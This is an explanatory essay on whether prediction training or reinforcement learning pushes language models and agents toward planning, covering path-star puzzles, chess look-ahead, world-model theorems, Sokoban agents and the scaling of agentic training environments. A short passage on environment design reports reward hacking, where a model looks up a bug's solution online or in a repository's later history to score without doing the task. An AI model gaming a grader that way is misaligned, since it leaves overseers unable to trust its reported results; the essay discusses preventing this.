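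Frydenlund's explanation is that all these changes let the model learn the task in parts. If a question asks for the route from 10 to 7, the model can find 31 with one backward step. It needs two steps if the route ends at 52 and three if it ends at 18. The easy questions therefore teach a skill that the hard ones can build on, much as simple tasks did in the experiments by Minniti and colleagues. Varying the number of arms didn't seem to help, even though it also makes the puzzles more varied. The variety that matters here is in difficulty, which gives gradient descent a gradual path to the full solution.

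Changing the order of the text can have a similar effect. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied a later part of the route and inserted it before the first node, between two special markers. They kept the usual architecture and loss, except that the loss ignored the prediction of the opening marker. In the example, the model might have to predict 52 before it sees 31, which takes a single backward step from the goal. With 20 arms of five nodes, accuracy rose from 5% to 100%, even when the model didn't write out the inserted part at test time. With two arms of ten nodes, it stayed at about 50% unless the model first wrote its own intermediate goal, which raised it to 91%.

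The same method helped on a more complicated task, running an algorithm that finds groups of nodes that can all reach one another. It raised accuracy from 27% to 48% on the largest graphs reported. Some developers, including DeepSeek with V4, already train large models to predict further ahead.

These results refute the strong claim that teacher forcing makes the path-star task unlearnable. The weaker claim still holds, because ordinary training fails on the plain version of the task and all of Frydenlund's fixes failed on larger graphs. Frydenlund expects the problem to be much less severe in more complex tasks, because they usually contain easier parts. Ordinary text probably contains many easy versions of hard problems, although nobody has measured how common they are.

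It is also debatable whether the puzzle tests planning. Frydenlund had models list the first and last node of every arm as pairs before they had to choose an arm. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The models could find the first nodes but not the last nodes that went with them. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is piecing an arm together from shuffled links. Tracing the only route back from the goal isn't a search either. The path-star results therefore show that teacher forcing can remove the training signal for a multi-step computation, whether or not it involves search.

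### What happens when a model reads its own output?

A common objection to next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate when a model writes a long text, especially since teacher forcing gives it no practice recovering from them.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish error accumulation from the path-star failure. Errors accumulate when a model that has learned to predict well fails to carry out a long task. On the path-star task, the model goes wrong at the first choice because it never learned how to make that choice. When they gave the small transformer the correct first node, it completed even arms of 40 nodes with very few errors.

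They argue that checking and backtracking could correct accumulated errors but not a failure of this kind. That seems too strong for their own puzzle. A model could write out one arm, notice that it ends at the wrong node and try another. It would need at most one attempt per arm, and every step except the final check could be done by lookup. This search in written reasoning would work without any planning inside the forward pass. But the search is short only because the puzzle has a single choice. Ten choices in a row, with 20 options each, would give about ten trillion routes to try.

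A model that acts can also draw false conclusions from its own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data records an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

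Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks each box with a probability of 50%. In the records, the opened box always contained the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that its box does too. The real probability is still 50%, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, isn't evidence of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues express the error as an extra factor in the model's beliefs. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the model observes afterwards. When the model watches an expert, it should use:

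P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

When the model chose the action without knowing θ, it should leave out the middle factor, P(*a* | θ).

A test of the difference used five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and picks each of the others 10% of the time. Before the first turn, the model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the probability it gives machine 3 rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best, and this outweighs the loss. If the model updates only on the loss, the probability falls to about 8%.

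Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 turns each. The version that treated its choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two of its runs. In one run, it picked the same bad machine 19 times and won only five times. The corrected version explored more and ended up mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the results.

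Language models could make the same mistake. A person who writes "I checked, and the museum opens at nine" has probably checked. If a model produces that sentence without checking, it may still treat nine o'clock as a known fact when predicting the text that follows. The problem disappears if the model has all the information the writer had, and it matters little if the rest of the text makes the missing facts clear.

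More text of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the records don't contain what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while an informed expert shows what they would have done in the same situation. A fixed record can't provide this, because it doesn't show how the expert would have responded once the model chooses differently. They call learning such behaviour from records alone an open problem.

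The slot-machine records also contain no exploration, because the expert already knows which machine is best. A model can predict the records well by working out which machine the expert prefers, without learning to try the machines and compare the results. Records of people who had to find the best machine themselves would contain exploration, but the model would still only have to predict it.

### Can prediction demand look-ahead?

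Predicting recorded choices can require planning, and chess is the best example. A strong player chooses a move for its consequences, so working out those consequences helps to predict it. The record includes the earlier moves, but a model can rarely use them to look up the next one.

The Leela Chess Zero network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead learned from a target of this kind. Its developers trained it to predict the results of an earlier model's tree searches rather than having it learn by playing, so its own choices had no effect on the positions it saw. Gradient descent therefore produced look-ahead without closed-loop training of this network, although the earlier model had to do the searching.

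Jenner and colleagues also identified some of the components responsible. One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the square where a later move would land to the square of the immediate move. Blocking that connection cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from reading the square where the later move would land, the effect was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network apparently computes what the piece could do once it gets there, which a stored link between positions and good moves would not explain.

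*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes another network that plays chess strongly without a separate search program. "Amortized" planning means doing the planning computation in advance, during training, so that the trained network can answer quickly. Jenner and colleagues note that this network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, and suggest that it may also look ahead internally. They did not examine the network, and strong play alone could come from stored patterns.

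Cruz also found look-ahead in Leela's network, but Sandmann and colleagues showed that a learned preference for safe play can override it. This is unsurprising, since training rewarded the network for matching the earlier search's results using whatever mix of look-ahead and heuristics worked best.

Prediction produced look-ahead in chess but not on the path-star task, probably because chess offers easier versions of the same problem. In some positions, the best move wins a piece at once, and in others the benefit comes one or two moves later. A network can learn to look one move ahead, predict better as a result and then extend the method. The plain path-star task uses only one arm length, and Frydenlund's models did better when the lengths varied. Leela's network can also pass information between any two squares, like the transformer that solved the path-star task in 2024.

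Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Every example in Leela's training data also comes from a search, while choices made by searching make up a small part of internet text. Chess therefore shows that prediction can demand look-ahead, but gives little evidence of how strongly ordinary pretraining demands it.

### When does the text show the plan?

A bare list of chess moves omits the players' reasoning, so a model predicting the moves has to do any look-ahead within the forward pass. The same applies to a finished computer program that begins by defining a function used 200 lines later. The model has to predict the definition before it reaches the code that shows why the programmer needed it.

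Sometimes an explanation appears only after the choice it explains. In an annotated chess game, the comment "White gives up the rook to open the king's position" usually follows the move, so the model has to predict the sacrifice before it reads the reason. The move then makes the comment easier to predict, much as the first node of an arm makes the later nodes easier to predict.

When a text gives the reasoning before the choice, the model has less to compute at each step. Suppose a chess player writes that taking the pawn loses the queen, that retreating is too slow, and that the best move is therefore the rook sacrifice. The model can predict the final choice largely from the preceding text, and each earlier step takes less computation than the whole decision would. The reversed path-star answer is the simplest case, because it contains the backward steps that the model would otherwise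 have to perform internally. Such text can teach a model to search in its written reasoning while reducing the need to search within a forward pass.

Even text that includes reasoning may leave out much of the search. A published proof usually omits the approaches that failed. When a textbook suggests substituting *x* + 1, the author generally knows that the substitution works. A model can learn to predict such suggestions accurately, but a substitution it proposes itself may fail, and predicting the textbook never required it to notice the failure and try something else.

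## Does training by acting put more pressure on a model to plan?

If a model has to solve the textbook problem itself, a useless substitution leaves it without an answer and without a reward. Closed-loop training maximizes the expected total reward over the model's own trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one attempt:

J(θ) = average, over trajectories produced by π_θ, of (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T)

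Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy they produce and *r*ₜ for the reward after step *t*. In many tasks, every reward except the last is zero. By contrast, the pretraining loss is an average over recorded texts, which don't depend on the weights.

The model generates the trajectories it trains on, so it faces the consequences of its own mistakes. In the earlier example of an internet repair, if the model asks a bad question, training does not replace it with a recorded one.

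Late outcomes also determine how training treats early choices. In the simplest method, policy gradient, the loss for one attempt with total reward *R* is:

Loss = −*R* × [ log π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) + … + log π(*a*_T | *h*_T) ]

Each *a*ₜ is an action, and *h*ₜ is everything the model has seen before choosing it. If a repair succeeds after ten steps, training makes all ten actions more likely, including an opening question that did not help until the end.

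In the ten-decision repair, a model that knows the first nine decisions and guesses the last would quadruple its reward by learning the last one. But a model that guesses all ten succeeds only about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Closed-loop training on long tasks therefore works much better if the model is already fairly competent.

None of this necessarily leads to planning. If restarting the router fixes nearly every fault, training by acting will reinforce that habit, and the model will never need to compare options.

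### Does a capable agent need a model of its environment?

An agent that plans has to predict what its actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must have this knowledge, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. By a world model they mean an approximation of *P*, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Their theorem assumes that:

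- the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change;
- the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random;
- for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its actions can then estimate every such probability, with an error of at most:

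√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed 70% of the time. A researcher asks it either to press the left button and then succeed in at most *k* of 100 attempts, or to press the right button and then succeed in more than *k*. A perfect agent presses the right button if *k* is 60 and the left button if *k* is 80. It switches at about 70, which reveals the success rate. A less capable agent might switch a little too early or too late.

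The maximum error shrinks as the number of sub-goals, which Richens and colleagues call the depth of the goal, increases. With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.22 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at a depth of 1,001 must know this probability to within 0.065. But if *P* is 0.001, the maximum error at a depth of 101 is about five times *P*, so a good agent may know almost nothing about such rare events.

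Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a world model if it only has to reach its goals in the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, nobody can work out anything useful about the environment's transition probabilities from its behaviour.

In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

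The theorem requires little variety. Its proof uses only a small set of either-or goals in one environment, and their depth matters most. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent that adapts to changes in the environment itself has more to learn. If two things always change together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing which causes the other, but it may need to know once somebody alters one of them.

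### Why isn't a world model a search?

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows what information a policy contains, not whether the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would hold for an agent that only looks up the best first action for each either-or goal in a table. A researcher could work out the robot's 70% success rate from that table, even though the agent never predicts anything.

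An agent that has to handle every goal couldn't store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. The compression argument, rather than the theorem itself, then gives a reason to expect the agent to calculate its actions from a world model. However, a general calculation doesn't have to involve comparing candidate plans.

The theorem also separates acting from predicting less clearly than it may seem. A model trained on repair logs has to predict how customers answer, so training on recorded text can reward a world model too. But it often doesn't reward using that world model to choose an action.

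The link between world models and planning is even weaker in Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the full state. The proof requires δ below one half, since an agent that always chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough.

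In the extended version, an optimal agent can choose a button and then move at random, because it will eventually make all the required attempts. It has to know which result is more likely, but it doesn't need to plan a route. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If every state looks the same and the goals refer only to what the agent can see, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the probabilities.

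Two other papers are about agents that have to infer hidden facts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that doing well on average across suitable bets about future observations requires some internal means of prediction, although the bets alone don't generally reveal everything the agent predicts. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face, so whatever they know about their current world has to be in their memory. This setting is closer to that of a language model that has to work out from error messages what kind of system it is using.

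### What did a Sokoban agent learn?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by playing it for 250 million steps. Its designers had given it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

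Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They first trained probes on the network's activity to predict two things for each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever would, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these directions much better than similar probes that read the board directly. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a gap or other flaw.

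The researchers then tested whether these routes control the agent's behaviour. They built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They changed its activity to represent "never" on the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions:

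| Change to the network's activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Its plans became steadily more accurate over those rounds. During training, the agent started to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the probes began to detect clear plans.

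The network's planning resembles bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, it first represented a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

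The network represents a plan and can abandon it for another before acting, which is much closer to search as Hubinger and colleagues define it than what the rhyme experiments showed. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes from individual examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that it follows them. The interventions don't show how the network scores competing routes.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, much as written reasoning does for a language model. They showed that training rewards this behaviour. Walking in circles doesn't bring any boxes closer to their targets, so it helps only by improving later moves.

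However, the Sokoban network differs greatly from a standard language model. It is recurrent, so it can run the same layers repeatedly while keeping its internal state, and its memory has one location for each square of the grid. A search that spreads from square to square suits this design much better than a transformer's fixed stack of layers. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a non-recurrent network, so recurrence may not be essential. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

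The experiments also don't show whether acting was necessary, which would require comparing the network with a similar one trained to predict recorded solutions. Leela Chess Zero's network learned to look ahead from prediction alone. The puzzle may matter as much as the training method, since nearly every level needs a different route and one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

### Does reinforcement learning make language models better planners?

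*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training on route-finding in a fixed network of 100 nodes. A small one-layer transformer receives a start and a target and must write a path between them. Many planning tasks have this form. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, each arrangement is a node and each legal move is a link.

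They proved that, if the model chooses each step from only the target and the current node, the best it can do in supervised training is to copy frequencies:

p(next node | target, current node) = times this step occurred ÷ times this target and current node occurred together

Suppose ten training paths to node 40 pass through node 12, and eight of them continue to node 7. The model will then choose node 7 with 80% probability. If no training path to node 40 passes through node 12, the loss doesn't constrain the model's choice there. Other paths might show that 12 links to 7 and that 7 leads to 40, but supervised training doesn't push the model to combine these facts.

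When the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, policy gradient has the same loss as supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced. It has an advantage over supervised training on the original paths because the model sometimes finds correct paths that the original data didn't contain. In the experiments, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while further supervised training on the original paths reduced it.

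But reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Policy gradient kept doing this even after the model had solved every training problem. Eventually the model gave only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited accuracy. Losing variety could matter for search in written reasoning, because a model that always produces the same idea has no alternatives to compare.

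Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, in which the model estimates the future reward of each possible next step. When only complete correct paths earned a reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero. It did much better with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each step along a link that doesn't exist. Its score for each possible next step then approaches a simple sum:

score = (1 if the link exists) + (1 if the target is reachable from there) − 1

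Here the model looks up two facts in a stored map and adds them, without following any route to see where it leads. A stored map is enough because the network of nodes never changes, whereas every puzzle in the path-star task has a new graph. The assumption that each choice depends only on the target and the current node also leaves little room for search. Reinforcement learning made this model better at finding routes, but the theory gives no reason to think that the model searches.

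### Is the difference in the training data?

If policy gradient amounts to supervised training on the model's own successes, supervised training on similar data should work about as well. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers.) Reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the 7-billion-weight model's average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem helped less.

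That comparison was uneven because the reinforcement-learning run had used eight attempts at each problem. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised training the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on the other tests. About 98,000 of these attempts had wrong final answers, but they may still contain useful steps. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning. Larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other subjects.

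However, 90% of the best mixture came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so exploration had already shaped most of the solutions used in supervised training. The study is good evidence that a model can learn from records of successful exploration, but it doesn't show that exploration was unnecessary.

Answer format may also explain some of the differences. After supervised training on a larger model's solutions, the model scored only 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 10. It probably failed to give its answers in the expected form.

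Wang and colleagues found a loss of variety, whereas Hou and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning will make all correct answers about equally likely. Both may be right, because the prediction comes from analysing a single idealized update from a neutral starting point. When a model is trained repeatedly on sampled answers, a method that happens to appear more often can receive more reinforcement and displace the others.

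Neither study covers long tasks with tools. On a maths problem, the model can react to its own earlier reasoning, but nothing outside the model responds until the answer is complete. The studies are therefore better evidence about search in written reasoning than about planning in an environment.

### Reinforcement learning on pretraining text

Reinforcement learning can also base its rewards on recorded text. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had models read part of a document, write out some reasoning and then predict the next sentence. A second model compared the prediction with the text that followed and gave a reward of 1 if the meaning matched, or 0 if it didn't. In a variant, the model filled in a missing passage after reading the text on both sides.

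Training reinforces reasoning that leads to a good prediction, which could encourage the model to search in its written reasoning. Before the last chapter of a detective novel, for instance, it could check each suspect against the clues. Because the reward depends on meaning, the model also has no incentive to use its capacity to predict commas.

The training method concentrates on sentences of moderate difficulty rather than giving every token equal weight. For each passage, the model makes eight attempts, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, training favours none of them. When the model predicts a sentence correctly half the time, 99% of groups contain both successes and failures, compared with only 8% when it predicts the sentence correctly 1% of the time.

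Li and colleagues first used supervised training to teach a 4-billion-weight model to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning on text then raised its score on difficult science questions from 31.3 to 39.4, and on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 20.6 to 27.2. When they added ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the competition score reached 29.9, compared with 27.6 without the text stage. These comparisons don't show how much the model would have gained from more next-token prediction on the same text, or whether its reasoning involved more search.

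In this training, the model's output affects what it sees next only within its own reasoning. An early mistake in the reasoning can spoil the prediction, but the prediction doesn't change the document. If the model names the wrong murderer in a novel, it gets no reward for that sentence, but the next passage it sees still comes from the original novel.

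## How varied is agentic training, and what does more variety achieve?

In an agentic environment, by contrast, a model's mistakes affect what it sees next. Developers now build thousands of these environments, but that count doesn't show how many different policies they require.

### What does an environment consist of?

For a 2026 newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take, plus the context that determines what those actions do, such as files or a simulated application. A task adds a prompt and a grader, usually a program or another language model that scores the attempt. For example, if the environment is a copy of Excel, the prompt might ask for a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's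 table with a reference solution.

One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often holds only one, because setting up a separate copy of a repository for each bug is fairly easy. A developer with 1,000 coding environments may therefore have fewer tasks than a developer with ten office programs.

### How do developers make environments?

Some environments are handmade copies of websites and applications. According to Barber and Denain, a website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Each task usually costs another $200 to $2,000. Many of these copies are poor. One researcher complained that people use AI to hastily build buggy websites that are useless for training.

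Developers can also build tasks from real software. They take a version of a code repository that fails some of its tests, ask the model to fix the code, and use the tests to grade the result. One training set of this kind, SWE-Gym, has about 2,400 problems from only 11 repositories.

The cheapest method is synthesis, in which AI systems build the environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes symbolic synthesis, which produces explicit rules such as program code, from neural synthesis, in which a neural network simulates the environment's responses. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one synthetic environment at about $4.

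*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used symbolic synthesis to make 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. The researchers took themes from descriptions of real online services, tool documentation and product plans. For each theme, an AI agent searched the web for data and organized it into a database. A second agent wrote tools for reading and changing the database, and tests for each tool. The researchers kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests.

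For many of the tasks, a program picked a chain of tools in which one tool's output was often the input for the next. It ran the chain to get the correct answer, and a language model wrote a request that the chain would satisfy. Other tasks started from a request, and a language model wrote a complete program to solve it. The researchers kept a task only if a test agent solved it at least twice in five attempts.

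### What do laboratories look for?

Barber and Denain's interviewees cared most about preventing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might find the solution online or look up the real programmer's fix in the repository's later history. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and several interviewees said the hardest part of producing more tasks is keeping their quality high.

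Laboratories also want tasks of suitable difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers might replace the task with harder ones. Training then concentrates on tasks that the model's current habits can't solve. One researcher wanted a smooth range of difficulty, which also helped Frydenlund's models learn the path-star task.

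In the same article, a researcher said that tasks should not be "disparate" but should build on common skills. This makes sense for a developer, because a model learns faster when one task helps with the next. But choosing tasks that share skills also keeps down *N*, the number of distinct policies that the tasks require.

### What exactly are developers scaling?

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, point out that researchers use "environment scaling" for several different practices. They reserve the term for adding environments with different rules, and distinguish this from adding tasks or attempts. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also vary the harness, the code around the model. An expense-report program can illustrate all four:

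| What developers add | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | More attempts at filing the same report | The task, the program and the harness |
| Tasks | Finding duplicate claims in the same program | The program and the harness |
| Environments | A program with different approval rules | Perhaps only the general kind of work |
| Harnesses | Different tool names, or a shorter record of earlier steps | The task and the program |

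The boundaries aren't firm, so two papers can use different names for nearly the same change. Zhang and colleagues count a change in the available actions as a new environment, while Bai and colleagues treat how tools are presented as part of the harness.

### Do more environments make better agents?

Dong and colleagues trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 of their environments, then tested the models on database work, web search, tool use over several turns of conversation and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, and further increases helped less and less. In their 2025 survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, Huang, Li and colleagues also name diminishing returns from simply adding more kinds of environment as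 a key challenge.

Part of the increase comes from training on agentic tasks at all, rather than from variety. The 18.4% for zero environments is the average score of Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-weight model Dong and colleagues started from, before any of this training. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the average gain. They also don't say whether the models with more environments received more training.

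He and colleagues controlled for this. Their models always trained on 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, with eight attempts at each, whether these pairings involved 8 environments or 256. In separate experiments, they varied the number of tasks and the number of attempts per pairing. They fitted each set of results to the same kind of curve:

L = *K* · *D*^(−α) + L∞

*D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. L is the negative logarithm of the success rate on new problems, so it falls as the model improves, and L∞ is the part that remains however large *D* becomes. *K* sets the scale, and the exponent α shows how quickly the avoidable loss, L − L∞, shrinks. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a code interpreter, the results were:

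| What increases | α | Reduction in avoidable loss per doubling | Growth needed to halve avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% | About 550 times |

The order was the same for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, for two other model families, and for coding, web, application and search tasks. For the Qwen3 models, He and colleagues list exponents of 0.35 to 0.46 for environments, 0.21 to 0.28 for tasks and 0.09 to 0.13 for attempts. They report 18 combinations of model, training algorithm and domain in their main comparison, but their table lists only 10. They claim that the order is reliable, but not the exact exponents.

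The benefits of adding tasks and adding environments also depend on each other. With few environments, adding tasks made almost no difference. A model that has seen only one or two sets of rules may learn habits that fail under others, however many tasks it practises.

The size of the exponents is hard to reconcile with the paper's preliminary runs, which used the same model and the same kind of problem. Doubling the number of environments from 256 to 512 raised the success rate only from 31.2% to 31.5%. With an exponent of 0.41 and the reported L∞ of about 0.10, it should have risen to about 41%. In those runs, quadrupling the attempts from two to eight raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points, while quadrupling the environments from 64 to 256 raised it by 3.1. These results don't refute the order, because the two ranges may lie on different parts of their curves, but they are a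 reason not to extrapolate from the fitted values.

### What kind of difference between environments helps?

For the mathematics problems, He and colleagues' environments were all variants of a single Python tool. Some kept variables between calls, while others blocked a common software library or cut off the output after 200 characters. These differences in the rules are real but much smaller than the difference between a spreadsheet and a web shop.

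He and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to separate the effect of new worlds, such as different code repositories or applications, from that of variants of the same world. They kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of training constant. A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of problems from repositories it had never seen, while a model trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. For applications, success rose from 28.1% to 36.5%.

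This is the paper's best evidence that variety itself helps, since it doesn't depend on fitting a curve. The fitted exponents also support this, at 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for variants. On the mathematics problems, changing only an environment's content, such as its starting data, gave an exponent of 0.07. But none of these experiments used more than 11 worlds, and going from four repositories to eight raised success by only 0.9 points.

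Real environments also seem to be more useful than synthetic ones. When He and colleagues mixed the two in equal numbers, they estimated that a synthetic environment was 59% to 71% as useful as a real one, depending on how it was made. With the best method, results fell 5% below those from real environments alone once synthetic environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. For synthetic tasks, the same drop occurred at around three to one.

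### What does varying the harness achieve?

Bai and colleagues divided a harness into five parts: the initial instructions, the tools, the way results appear, the management of earlier text and the working procedure. They made three versions of each part, which can be combined in 3⁵ = 243 ways. One version of the tools, for example, gives them meaningless names and adds decoys that do nothing.

They trained on only 18 of these combinations, chosen so that each pair of versions from different parts appears together exactly twice. They then tested the models on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, a commercial harness not used in training. Across three sets of office and coding tasks, a 4-billion-weight model averaged 39.0%, compared with 29.8% for the same model trained with a single harness. For a 30-billion-weight model, the averages were 42.8% and 37.3%.

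After training with a single harness, the larger model scored 59.8% on one set of tasks with that harness but only 48.1% with unfamiliar combinations. After training with 18 harnesses, it scored 59.6% and 58.6%. The added variety did not make the model better at the tasks in the original harness, but the model no longer relied on the details of that harness. This resembles the benefit of varied contexts in Behnia and colleagues' experiments with artificial facts.

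More variety didn't always help. With the same amount of training, the smaller model did worse after training on all 243 harnesses than on the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test. But He and colleagues found that training on more combinations of environment features did help. Models trained on 16 environments that together included every available feature reached 27.8%, while models trained on 256 environments reached 34.5%.

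The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Bai and colleagues used 16 tasks in each of 300 training steps, or 4,800 in total, so with 243 harnesses, each harness got only about 20 tasks. In He and colleagues' main experiments, the models trained on each of 256 environments 1,000 times. Variety probably helps only with enough training.

### Do these counts raise *N*?

No measure of diversity captures *N* directly, and Li, Jin and colleagues describe evaluating environment diversity as under-researched. Removing duplicates can change the counts a lot. He and colleagues generated 2,048 environments for the mathematics problems, but only 256 had different rules. Of their 10,240 tasks, 6,120 needed a different pattern of tool calls.

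They also had three people judge whether the two tasks in each of 500 pairs required materially different skills or ways of using tools. This comes closer to measuring *N* than comparing wording does. Comparing tool calls matched the majority judgement for 87% of pairs, and comparing embeddings of the task descriptions matched it for 80%. However, two tasks can require materially different skills and still have a lot in common, so even this standard probably gives far too high a figure for *N*.

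Zhang and colleagues propose a test for whether two environments, E and E′, are really different:

*d*(E, E′) = largest value, over policies π, of *D*( P(*z* | π, E), P(*z* | π, E′) )

Here *z* is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps. *D* measures how much the probabilities of such records differ between the two environments. If *D* is zero for every policy tried, the agent can't tell the environments apart, and they count as one even if their code differs.

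This removes disguised duplicates, but it doesn't show that the remaining environments need separate policies. Two online shops with different products and layouts are easy to tell apart, yet one policy (find the search box, filter by price, compare the results) may work in both. A single environment can also require many policies, as an environment containing the maze corpus would.

Counting combinations can overstate the variety of training. In the harness experiments, 13,500 training tasks and 243 harnesses make about 3.3 million possible pairs, but the harnesses are built from only 15 component versions, and a model can learn to handle each version separately. The larger model did almost as well with unfamiliar combinations as with the original harness, so it didn't need a new policy for each combination.

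The 1,978 environments in *Agent-World* may have even more in common, because the same process built them all. Each has a database and tools for reading or changing it. A routine such as "find the customer's number, then pass it to the next tool" could help in nearly all of them, whether the customers are buying flights or furniture.

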